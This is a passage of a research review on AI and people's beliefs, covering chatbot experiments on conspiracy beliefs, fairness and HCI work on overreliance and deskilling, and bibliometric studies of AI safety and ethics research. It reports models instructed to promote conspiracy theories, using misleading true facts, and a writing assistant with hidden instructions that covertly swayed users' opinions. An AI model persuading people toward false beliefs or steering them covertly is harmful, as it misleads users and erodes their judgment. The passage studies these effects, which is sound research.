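To find out why talking to an AI reduced belief, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts* (2026) removed one element of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version but by only 3.8 when the model was told to persuade without facts or reasoning. It made no detectable difference whether participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, or whether they thought they were in a debate, but these comparisons could only have detected large differences, of about 6 or 7 points or more.

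In a further experiment with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the conspiracy theory and by 1.4 after an unrelated one. A single tailored message achieved about four fifths of the effect of a full conversation. Conversation itself seems to matter less than answering each person's reasons. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, also supports this, since the effect persisted when participants thought the AI was human.

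Fresh rumors were harder to correct. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. Two months after the Trump experiment, the people who had discussed the conspiracy theory also had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

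The basic result looks solid, but members of the original team ran most of these experiments, nearly always with paid American volunteers. None of the experiments shows that convinced believers would seek out such a conversation.

### The same result as a dangerous capability

Misinformation researchers see a chatbot that weakens belief in conspiracy theories as a remedy. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that search engines could answer conspiracy-related searches with tailored summaries of accurate information. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes the chatbot's answers as "calm, cool and collected".

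To a safety researcher, the experiment shows that a general-purpose model can change strongly held beliefs in under ten minutes when someone instructs it to. Shah and colleagues' agenda classes persuasion under misuse for this reason. The 2024 paper also warns that, without safeguards, such models might talk people into false beliefs, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised the same possibility by asking, "What if we flipped the switch?" The paper calls the balance between persuasion for true and for false claims a key open question.

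Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Pennycook and Rand again took part, this time with researchers from FAR.AI, an AI safety organization. The researchers recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

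| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguing against a conspiracy theory had no consistent advantage over promoting it. In the first experiment, participants even rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily.

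Some results were encouraging. Very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory than for it. When the researchers corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. It often argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

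These results weaken one part of Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument, because persuading people one at a time no longer looks so difficult. Larger persuasion experiments with conversational AI support the same conclusion. The argument about distribution still applies to outsiders. The researchers paid their participants to talk to the chatbot, but a propagandist would have to find people willing to talk to his. The remedy has the same limit, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand concede that most entrenched believers are unlikely to choose such a conversation. This limit does not apply to a company whose chatbot people already consult, or to anyone who can influence that chatbot's answers.

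### What the working model misses

True statements that mislead are one difficulty for misinformation research. Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which philosophers and psychologists call paltering. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of conversations in which the model promoting the conspiracy theory made the most accurate claims. In these conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points with standard GPT-4o. Some of the claims may still have been false, so this doesn't prove that the true ones alone caused the increase. But a fact-checker checking such a conversation line by line would find little to flag.

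In this model, a false claim also has a sender, usually someone who believes it or passes it on. Nobody held the false beliefs in Joe Riley's report before Perplexity generated it. Many of the field's remedies target senders, for instance by closing their accounts or revealing who pays them, so they would not have applied here. Correcting the text would have helped Riley, but it would not have stopped the next user from getting a similar report.

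Limited access to conversations also restricts misinformation research. Researchers can trace a rumor on social media because people post it in public, but an ordinary chatbot conversation is normally available only to the user and the company. Costello, Pennycook and Rand could publish their participants' conversations because they had set up the chats themselves.

Public posts are a poor substitute for measuring private belief. In the experiment with the newest models, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say whether they would share it. When Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theory, private belief rose by 16 to 23 points. The share of people willing to post in its favor rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of the increases in willingness to post was statistically significant.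 A researcher who studied only social media posts might have concluded that the chatbots had almost no effect.

The effect of training is the hardest thing to fit into misinformation research's framework. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which had the same instruction to promote a conspiracy theory. One model raised belief by 23 points and the other lowered it by 14, a difference that must come from the models and their developers' safeguards. Misinformation researchers can measure that difference, but finding out which training decisions produced it would require records that Anthropic and OpenAI hold, and only those companies can retrain the models.

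## What do fairness research and human-computer interaction cover, and where do they stop?

The best-known fairness measures cannot detect an epistemic harm that affects everyone equally, though fairness researchers have other methods that can. Human-computer interaction researchers have shown that an AI system can shift its users' opinions, but their studies usually last a single session and use a model that the researchers did not train.

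### What the main fairness conference publishes

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the 224 papers and abstracts from the FAccT conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021. They placed 69 percent under fairness, 26 percent under transparency, 26 percent under accountability and 17 percent under long-term impact, with some papers counted more than once. The long-term impact category contained only about 38 papers. Trust and disinformation was its most common subject, though probably not the subject of all of them.

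Transparency research also concerns knowledge, since its most common subject was how to explain a model's decisions. But those papers cover whether people can understand the model, not how it affects their beliefs about everything else.

The most popular datasets at the conference covered personal income, criminal defendants and applicants for credit. They can help show whether a program treats one group more harshly than another, but they contain nothing about what anyone believes. When Laufer and colleagues asked members of the field which values the conference should add, the answers included agency and "truth vs. misinformation". Only 60 of the 918 people they contacted took part, so these views may not be typical.

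Newer counts suggest the balance has shifted. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched FAccT titles and abstracts from 2022 to 2025 for words associated with different AI risks. Words about factual accuracy and misinformation appeared in more papers than words for any other group of risks, including discrimination and hate speech. The search probably undercounts research on discrimination, because its published terms include neither "bias" nor "discrimination". Some shift is still plausible, because about a quarter of the conference's papers concerned generative AI, which produces falsehoods much more visibly than a credit-scoring program does.

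*Whose fairness?* (2026) covers 692 papers on AI bias. The number published each year rose from 53 in 2021 to 156 in 2025. Nearly half propose or study general methods for reducing bias, and about a fifth deal with language models.

### Stochastic parrots and epistemic injustice

The best-known fairness paper on language models is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two coauthors presented at FAccT in 2021. They asked whether language models could be too big. Some of their objections concern energy and cost, and two concern belief.

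The first is about training data, which developers collect from the internet. Some people write far more there than others, so a model trained on this data tends to reproduce the views of those who write most, and its users may mistake these for a neutral summary. The model can also preserve attitudes from the period when its text was written, after many people have abandoned them. This is an early account of what later authors called convergence.

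The second is about how people read. We normally understand a sentence by working out what its writer meant. Bender and her coauthors argue that a language model means nothing by its sentences, because it only joins words that tend to occur together in its training data. Readers find a meaning anyway. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent, so it gave the officers no reason for doubt, as a garbled one might have.

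Researchers still dispute whether language models understand anything. The warning about trust applies either way, because people can also trust a competent writer too much. But Bender and her coauthors supported the warning with argument and did not measure how often fluent text misleads readers.

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), by Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed, describes four ways in which generative AI can wrong someone as a knower, an idea taken from philosophy. Generative AI can repeat prejudices that already lead people to disbelieve certain speakers, and people can use it to fabricate evidence against those speakers. It can also misdescribe a community's experience because it lacks the community's concepts, and it can give people worse information when they ask in certain languages.

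Kay and her coauthors also worry about the state of collective knowledge, but each of these four injustices leaves some people worse off than others. A chatbot that made everyone slightly more credulous would damage people's judgment without clearly fitting any of the four.

### A taxonomy with a heading for each field

Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). FAccT published a revised version in 2022.

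| Area | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, offensive language, worse performance for some groups |
| Information hazards | Leaks of private or dangerous information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading answers, including bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation, fraud, harmful code, surveillance |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance on systems that seem human, exploitation of users' trust, stereotypes in how an assistant presents itself |
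| Automation, access and environmental harms | Energy use, effects on jobs, unequal access |

Weidinger and colleagues mainly sorted risks by how the harm arises. When a model gives someone the wrong drug dose because it learned bad information, they classify the result as a misinformation harm. They classify it as malicious use if a propagandist has the model write a falsehood. Human-computer interaction harms come from the conversation, for example when a user confides in a chatbot or trusts it too much because it talks like a person.

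One conversation can therefore involve several areas. The falsehoods in Bowen Wan's chats would count as misinformation harms, while her overreliance would come under HCI. Convergence and loss of skill have no entries of their own. The entry closest to convergence concerns models that reinforce exclusionary norms, and Weidinger and colleagues placed it under discrimination.

Weidinger and colleagues used these headings to classify harms, not to divide the work among academic fields, so a heading named after HCI does not show that HCI researchers were studying everything under it. The group included a safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A later expansion of the taxonomy, which Chalkidis and Søgaard use, added a seventh area that includes loss of control over AI.

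### When a harm falls on everyone alike

Many fairness measures compare how often something happens to two groups. Applied to a chatbot that misleads people, such a measure would be:

gap = | P(misled, given group A) − P(misled, given group B) |

Suppose a chatbot misleads 5 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B. A fairness researcher would object to the gap of 10 percentage points. If an update then raises both rates to 20 percent, the gap falls to zero even though the chatbot misleads more people in each group. The measure works as intended, because it was designed to detect unequal treatment. Laufer and colleagues found that most of the fairness papers at FAccT concerned differences in outcome between social groups.

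Fairness researchers also have methods that need no such comparison. In an audit, for instance, they can ask a system a fixed set of questions and record how it responds. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe two papers from FAccT in 2025 that looked for these more general harms. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes encouraged delusions and failed to recognize crises when people sought help with their mental health. Chandra and colleagues surveyed people who had used conversational AI and built a taxonomy of psychological risks from their experiences.

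Jon Kleinberg, who later worked on the FAccT review with Laufer, and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model to study what happens when everyone uses the same system. Their 2021 paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, shows that if several employers rank job applicants with the same algorithm, they can make worse hires overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgment. This can happen because a second employer's evaluation adds little if it comes from the same algorithm as the first. The paper is probably the best evidence that fairness research has tools for studying harms that don't single out a group. But its model is about hiring, where it is fairly clear what a better result would be. Applying it to convergence would require judging when a population's beliefs have become worse, which is much harder.

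Fairness researchers also have limited power over companies. Laufer and colleagues found that papers on accountability mostly proposed audits or industry standards that companies could use to govern themselves, and contained little about enforcement by regulators. An outside auditor can show that a chatbot flatters her when she tests it, but she usually can't show how often it flatters customers because she can't see their conversations.

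### Overreliance before chatbots

HCI researchers took much of their thinking about overreliance from people who studied cockpits and control rooms. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Its satellite receiver had lost its antenna connection soon after the ship left Bermuda, and for more than a day the officers relied on a display that was only estimating their position from speed and heading. American investigators blamed overreliance on automation, as they did two decades later in the Tesla crash that Raji and Dobbe discuss.

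Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied the standard vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997), which Raji and Dobbe cite. They defined "misuse" as relying on automation too much, "disuse" as neglecting it when it would help, and "abuse" as designers or managers automating a task without considering how people will perform alongside the machine. Disuse can also be dangerous, because a crew that has heard too many false alarms may ignore a real one.

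People tend to check a machine less when it has usually been right, and when they have other work to do. A more accurate system can therefore leave its users less prepared for its rare mistakes. Researchers had published this 19 years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treated systems that only give recommendations as fairly safe.

Around the same time, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, their term for the habit of using a machine's output as a substitute for looking carefully. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow the machine's bad advice when other evidence contradicts it. In simulated flights, people with an imperfect automated aid missed events that those without one usually caught. Joe Riley's refusal of treatment looks like the second kind of error.

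HCI researchers aim for appropriate reliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Telling people to trust machines less would not achieve this, because they would then reject good advice too. People need an independent way to check the advice. A ship's officer can consult other instruments, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar disease may have nothing comparable.

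### An assistant with an opinion

Automation bias leads to mistakes that someone could in principle identify. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a writing assistant could also influence people on a question with no agreed answer.

The researchers recruited 1,506 American adults online and showed them a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. Each participant had to write a reply of at least five sentences. A third of them, chosen at random, wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its words one at a time or ignore them. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when it helped one group, and that it is bad when it helped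 the other.

Both groups were about twice as likely to argue their assistant's side in their replies as people who wrote without an assistant. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But participants took only 11.5 percent of their sentences entirely from the assistant, and the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing.

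Afterwards, all participants answered a survey without the assistant. Among those who had written alone, 35 percent said that social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant had praised it. The favorable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. Both effects are small, but having an assistant cannot by itself explain why opinions moved in opposite directions.

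Few participants noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". They point out that a model may acquire an opinion by accident, without anyone choosing a message or an audience. Misinformation research usually describes a sender and a receiver, so its account fits this kind of persuasion poorly.

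The experiment covered only one topic, which Jakesch and colleagues chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it. The task took about six minutes on average, and participants gave their opinions soon after writing, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The assistant was much more one-sided than a company would normally want its product to be, because the researchers wanted to find out what such a system could do. They did not establish why opinions changed, but people may partly work out what they think from what they have just written. If so, the results may not apply to someone who only reads a chatbot's answers.

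### Thinking less and learning less

Other researchers have studied whether AI makes people think less or lose skills. At CHI in 2025, Lee and colleagues reported a survey of more than 300 knowledge workers. Those who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Participants said they spent their effort checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their work. But a survey cannot show that confidence caused people to think less, and people may be poor judges of how carefully they think.

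*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 software developers used an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it, and they were not significantly faster. Among those with the assistant, people who relied on it passively tended to learn less. This is fairly good evidence about learning, but it comes from a small group in a single session, and it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill they already had.

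The best-known evidence of actual skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterward. The doctors may have become less attentive once they were used to the AI's help, but the later patients were different, and something else at the clinics could have changed. The AI was also an image-recognition system rather than a conversational one.

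A larger trial suggests that people can also overlook how little they have learned. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe an experiment in which nearly 1,000 consultants tried unfamiliar data science tasks. Those with generative AI did better on the tasks but worse on technical questions about the skills involved, and they were more confident in what the AI could do.

Together, these studies suggest that people probably learn less from a task when AI does much of it for them. They provide much less evidence on whether years of asking a chatbot for advice would weaken someone's everyday judgment. Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves warn that most of the evidence on deskilling and addiction is self-reported at a single point in time or comes from narrow groups such as endoscopists.

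### What HCI researchers do with language models

*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on language models, out of 4,077 papers at the CHI conference from 2020 to 2024. The most common topics were communication and writing (23 percent), technologies for improving people's performance and productivity (17 percent), education (14 percent) and responsible computing (12 percent), which includes privacy, fairness and misinformation. About 61 percent of the reviewed papers introduced a new tool, compared with roughly a quarter of CHI papers in general.

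Pang and colleagues found only four papers that listed misinformation among the possible harms of their own work. More than four dealt with the subject, since the count covers only risks that researchers acknowledged, and some papers studied false or one-sided answers directly. For example, Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, and another team examined whether AI-powered search could reinforce echo chambers. Still, the low count suggests that people who build a tool seldom discuss how it might mislead its users.

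About 85 percent of the papers in the review used or studied OpenAI's closed GPT models. HCI researchers can change such a model's instructions or redesign its interface. One team built an interface that highlights possible falsehoods so that users read them more cautiously. But HCI researchers have no more access to the model's training than misinformation researchers do, and OpenAI may change the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. Some authors expected better models to fix the problems they found. Pang and colleagues caution that this could leave the models' developers responsible for whether the research is valid.

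HCI researchers have since paid more attention to the mind. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) summarizes a CHI workshop held that year on protecting and improving human thinking. In one contribution, researchers asked why anyone should still "invest epistemic labor" when generative AI is available.

### From single sessions to months of use

Researchers who build new interfaces often test them in a single session. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, explain that this can mislead researchers, since people may be enthusiastic about a tool because it is new, and later stop using it or use it for something its designers never intended. Longer studies are difficult because researchers have to maintain the software, keep participants from dropping out and decide how often to question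 them.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled studies of AI chatbots lasting three to twelve weeks. Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned participants to text or voice conversations and to different kinds of topics. People who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier, to socialize less and to depend on it more emotionally. Participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

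This study is the strongest evidence that such research can go beyond prototypes, since it involved a leading company's product and many people over a month. It also depended on that company's cooperation. Another frequently cited study, by Kosmyna and colleagues, compared people who wrote essays with AI, with a search engine or with neither. It lasted four months, but most participants attended only three sessions.

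Most of the longer studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe measured loneliness, attachment or intimacy. One three-week experiment tested a flattering chatbot, but it measured how participants saw their relationships, not whether their beliefs became less accurate. Participants in all such studies also know that researchers are recording them, which may change what they say to the chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues add that persuasion research has concentrated on single sessions, although small changes could accumulate over many conversations, and users and chatbots could build up harmful beliefs together.

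Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, note that psychologists, behavioral scientists and HCI researchers have led these longer studies. They want researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, to join them and use long-term effects on people when training models. For epistemic harms, that would mean measuring chatbot users' beliefs and judgment over months or years and comparing them with those of similar people who don't use chatbots. As chatbots spread, such non-users will become harder to find.

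## How separate are the fields, and which topics do publication counts show as rare?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together or discuss each other's positions, but the two fields are less separate than the headline figures suggest. At the main AI conferences, falsehood is a common subject, but research on how AI affects people's thinking is extremely rare. Most of the evidence comes from four studies that count papers or authors. None was designed to cover human-computer interaction or communication research, so a topic that looks rare in these counts may be common in those fields.

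### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate safety and ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. Nine are general conferences on machine learning or language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

To find the papers on safety or ethics, Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". This left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. In a test on 225 hand-labeled papers, the safety terms matched 41 percent of the papers that should have been excluded, and the ethics terms matched 56 percent. They therefore had a language model judge whether each remaining paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which reduced the total to 6,442. The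 model agreed with human annotators on more than 90 percent of a sample of 120 decisions.

Papers counted as safety if they contained only safety terms, as ethics if they contained only ethics terms, and as mixed if they contained both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Authors were classified the same way, based on the terms in all their papers. Of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, 1,233 were safety authors, 1,003 were ethics authors and 2,328 were mixed.

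Of the repeat authors, 51 percent had used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests that the fields are not closed to each other. Some of these authors may have used both vocabularies only because the fields have different names for shared concerns, since "interpretability" was a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term. But others probably publish in both fields, because only 9.5 percent of the papers used both vocabularies.

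The fields also share conferences. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. Even if all of those counted as pure ethics, at least half of the pure ethics papers must have appeared at the general AI conferences, where safety researchers also publish.

### How far 83 percent is from chance

Roytburg and Miller analyzed a network in which a link joins two people who have written a paper together. They found that its homophily, the share of links that join people in the same field, was 83.1 percent.

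To interpret that number, we need to know what it would be by chance. Roytburg and Miller compared it with networks in which they had shuffled the labels, and found that the real number was significantly higher. The baseline below is simple arithmetic on their author counts, not the baseline they used.

Suppose the 2,236 pure authors picked their co-authors without regard to field. The probability that both people in a pair work on safety would be about 1,233/2,236 squared, and the probability that both work on ethics would be about 1,003/2,236 squared:

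(1,233 / 2,236)² + (1,003 / 2,236)² ≈ 0.304 + 0.201 ≈ 0.505

Random mixing would thus give homophily of about 50 percent, with the other half of links crossing between the fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 17 percent cross, about a third as many as chance would produce. The separation is real on this measure, but readers who compare the 83 percent homophily with zero instead of 50 percent will overestimate it.

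The overall figure of 83.1 percent also seems to leave out the mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' stay within their own field. These percentages match the overall figure exactly if one counts only links among safety and ethics authors. If they calculated it that way, the figure excludes the half of repeat authors who are most likely to connect the fields.

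The labels also build in some homophily, because a joint paper's terms count toward both coauthors' labels and make them more alike. Taken literally, the labeling rule even makes cross-field links impossible, because a joint paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would turn at least one of them into a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller report such links, so they presumably used a looser rule for the network. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this effect, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers. A fair baseline would therefore be somewhat above 50 percent, but the published figures don't show how far above.

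Some separation would be expected, because researchers usually write with others who study the same problem. Two specialties within machine learning that had no disagreements would probably show considerable homophily too.

### How many people connect the fields

Two researchers who have never written a paper together may be connected through co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, Ana can reach Carla in two steps. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of authors could reach each other within a given number of steps.

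| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the safety-ethics pairs, 16.9 percent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when labels were assigned at random, which indicates a gap between the fields. But pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be within five steps, so part of the apparent distance between the fields may exist because ethics researchers work in many small groups. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for within-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

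The abstract also states that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller kept the claim in the conference version they published in July 2026. But their detailed results rank authors, not papers. The 5 percent of authors with the most collaborators lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

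Well-connected people carry most of the paths in nearly any network of collaborators, however one divides it into groups. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5 percent still carried 86.4 percent of the paths, compared with 88.1 percent under the real labels. Only that small difference has to do with safety and ethics in particular, so the 88.1 percent figure is weak evidence that a few dozen resignations could cut the fields off from each other.

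*What holds AI safety together?*, a much smaller study of safety alone, describes a more cohesive field. Social science PhD students hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, using reading lists and researchers' recommendations. More than 95 percent of the 1,815 authors were in a single connected network. Universities were at its center, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more insular despite publishing the most papers.

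Readers objected that 200 papers were too few and that the selection reflected one community's canon. One pointed out that research fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are. These objections are fair, and papers with long author lists also connect people easily, whether or not they talk to each other. The students acknowledged that the network's shape depends on which papers they include. The same is true of Roytburg and Miller's network, which excludes preprints, although much of the newest safety research appears only in that form.

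### Silence about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether researchers in each field read and discuss the other's work, which co-authorship cannot show. They used 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics sample contains everything from FAccT and AIES between 2018 and July 2025. The safety sample combines an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

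They distinguish four modes in which researchers can respond to tensions between the fields:

- In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side.
- In disengagement, they refuse to deal with the substance of the disagreement.
- In compartmentalized coexistence, each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only rhetorically.
- In critical bridging, they set out their disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

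A language model, GPT-6 Luna, sorted the papers by giving each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The model read the full text of every paper except the 19 for which it was unavailable.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
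|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Most of the 95.4 percent of papers counted as disengaged never refer to the other field. This is true of 75 percent of all ethics papers and 60 percent of all safety papers. Another 21 percent of ethics papers and 34 percent of safety papers do refer to it but still count as disengaged, usually because they mention it only in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets low scores simply by staying on its own subject. Someone who develops a better way to explain credit decisions, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

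The scores also fit compartmentalized coexistence rather badly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of this mode include collaborations that split fairness from alignment without asking how the two interact. But to score 3 for integration, a paper must argue explicitly that the fields' concerns are connected. A paper that only divided the work would score low and count as disengagement. The 72 papers therefore don't show how many researchers agreed to divide their labor, and such agreements could be more or less common than that number suggests.

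Confrontational papers were rare, and 26 of the 32 came from ethics. Some argued that fears of losing control of AI depend on abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others argued that attention to future catastrophes obscures present harms. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall into either of the modes with high integration.

Researchers in different fields can study the same things without mentioning each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared interests in explaining models' decisions, the quality of benchmarks and weak governance. The 59 papers that engaged with the other field concentrated on questions of values, such as whose preferences a model should learn. None of them dealt with robustness against attacks, which was a topic in about a fifth of the papers that did not engage.

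The classification is moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores agreed with the model's at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and revised their scores where they found those reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are less independent because the model's reasons influenced the revised scores. The check included only 100 randomly chosen disengaged papers, so it could have missed some bridging papers among the other 3,000 or so. Even if the true number of papers in the three rare modes were twice as high, more than 90 percent of papers would still be disengaged.

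### What eleven institutions publish

The studies above show how separate the fields are, but not which topics those fields neglect. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted topics in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

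They gave each institution credit in proportion to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper. They then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with different risks. Three of the topics bear on epistemic harm:

| Topic | Main search terms | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing | 8 | 53 |
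| Behavioral risks | Sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward hacking | 6 | 16 |
| Accuracy | Hallucinations, factual errors, coding errors | 24 | 28 |

The universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, so raw counts make the companies' coverage of misinformation and behavioral risks look worse than it was. Misinformation accounted for about 1.5 percent of university papers and 0.5 percent of company papers, but behavioral risks accounted for about 0.4 percent of each. The companies' six papers on behavioral risks also received more citations than the universities' sixteen, 581 compared with 198.

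The search terms match the topics only roughly. Phishing is fraud, usually through a message that tricks someone into giving away a password, but a paper about filtering such messages would count as misinformation research. Reward hacking doesn't necessarily affect anyone's beliefs. But the behavioral list has no term for overreliance, loss of skill or manipulation, so the counts could be too high or too low. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the behavioral papers dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots.

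Strauss and colleagues first had a language model assign each of 1,178 safety and reliability papers to exactly one of eight categories. One category, risks after deployment, explicitly included flattery, persuasion and addictiveness, but the model placed several papers on these subjects under alignment and other headings. The category counts therefore understated the already small amount of work on these subjects, so the researchers searched for them separately.

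A study's scope can produce the same impression. An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into eleven categories of safety research, two of which contained no papers. The largest category, improving the use of human feedback, contained 39 percent of the papers. No category covered effects on users' beliefs. The closest was "Honest AI", with three papers, but its main purpose is to help people detect a system's harmful goals and plans.

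Delaney and colleagues limited their survey to research on making new systems safe from large-scale accidents and misuse. They excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already in use and on the wider settings in which people use them. Their categories therefore give little evidence of whether the companies studied epistemic harms. Strauss and colleagues, who reused some of their data, chose a broader definition and still found few papers.

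### Ten papers out of 18,000

Chalkidis and Søgaard looked at the largest technical venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. These venues published about 18,000 papers in 2025. Roughly half were about generative AI, and more than 2,000 were about safety in a broad sense.

Information hazards and discrimination were the two most common safety topics in the search from 2022 to 2025. Malicious uses and harmful content, such as violent or sexual material, were much less common. Cognitive and mental health was the least common, with 10 papers in 2025, or about one paper in 1,800 and fewer than one in 200 of the safety papers.

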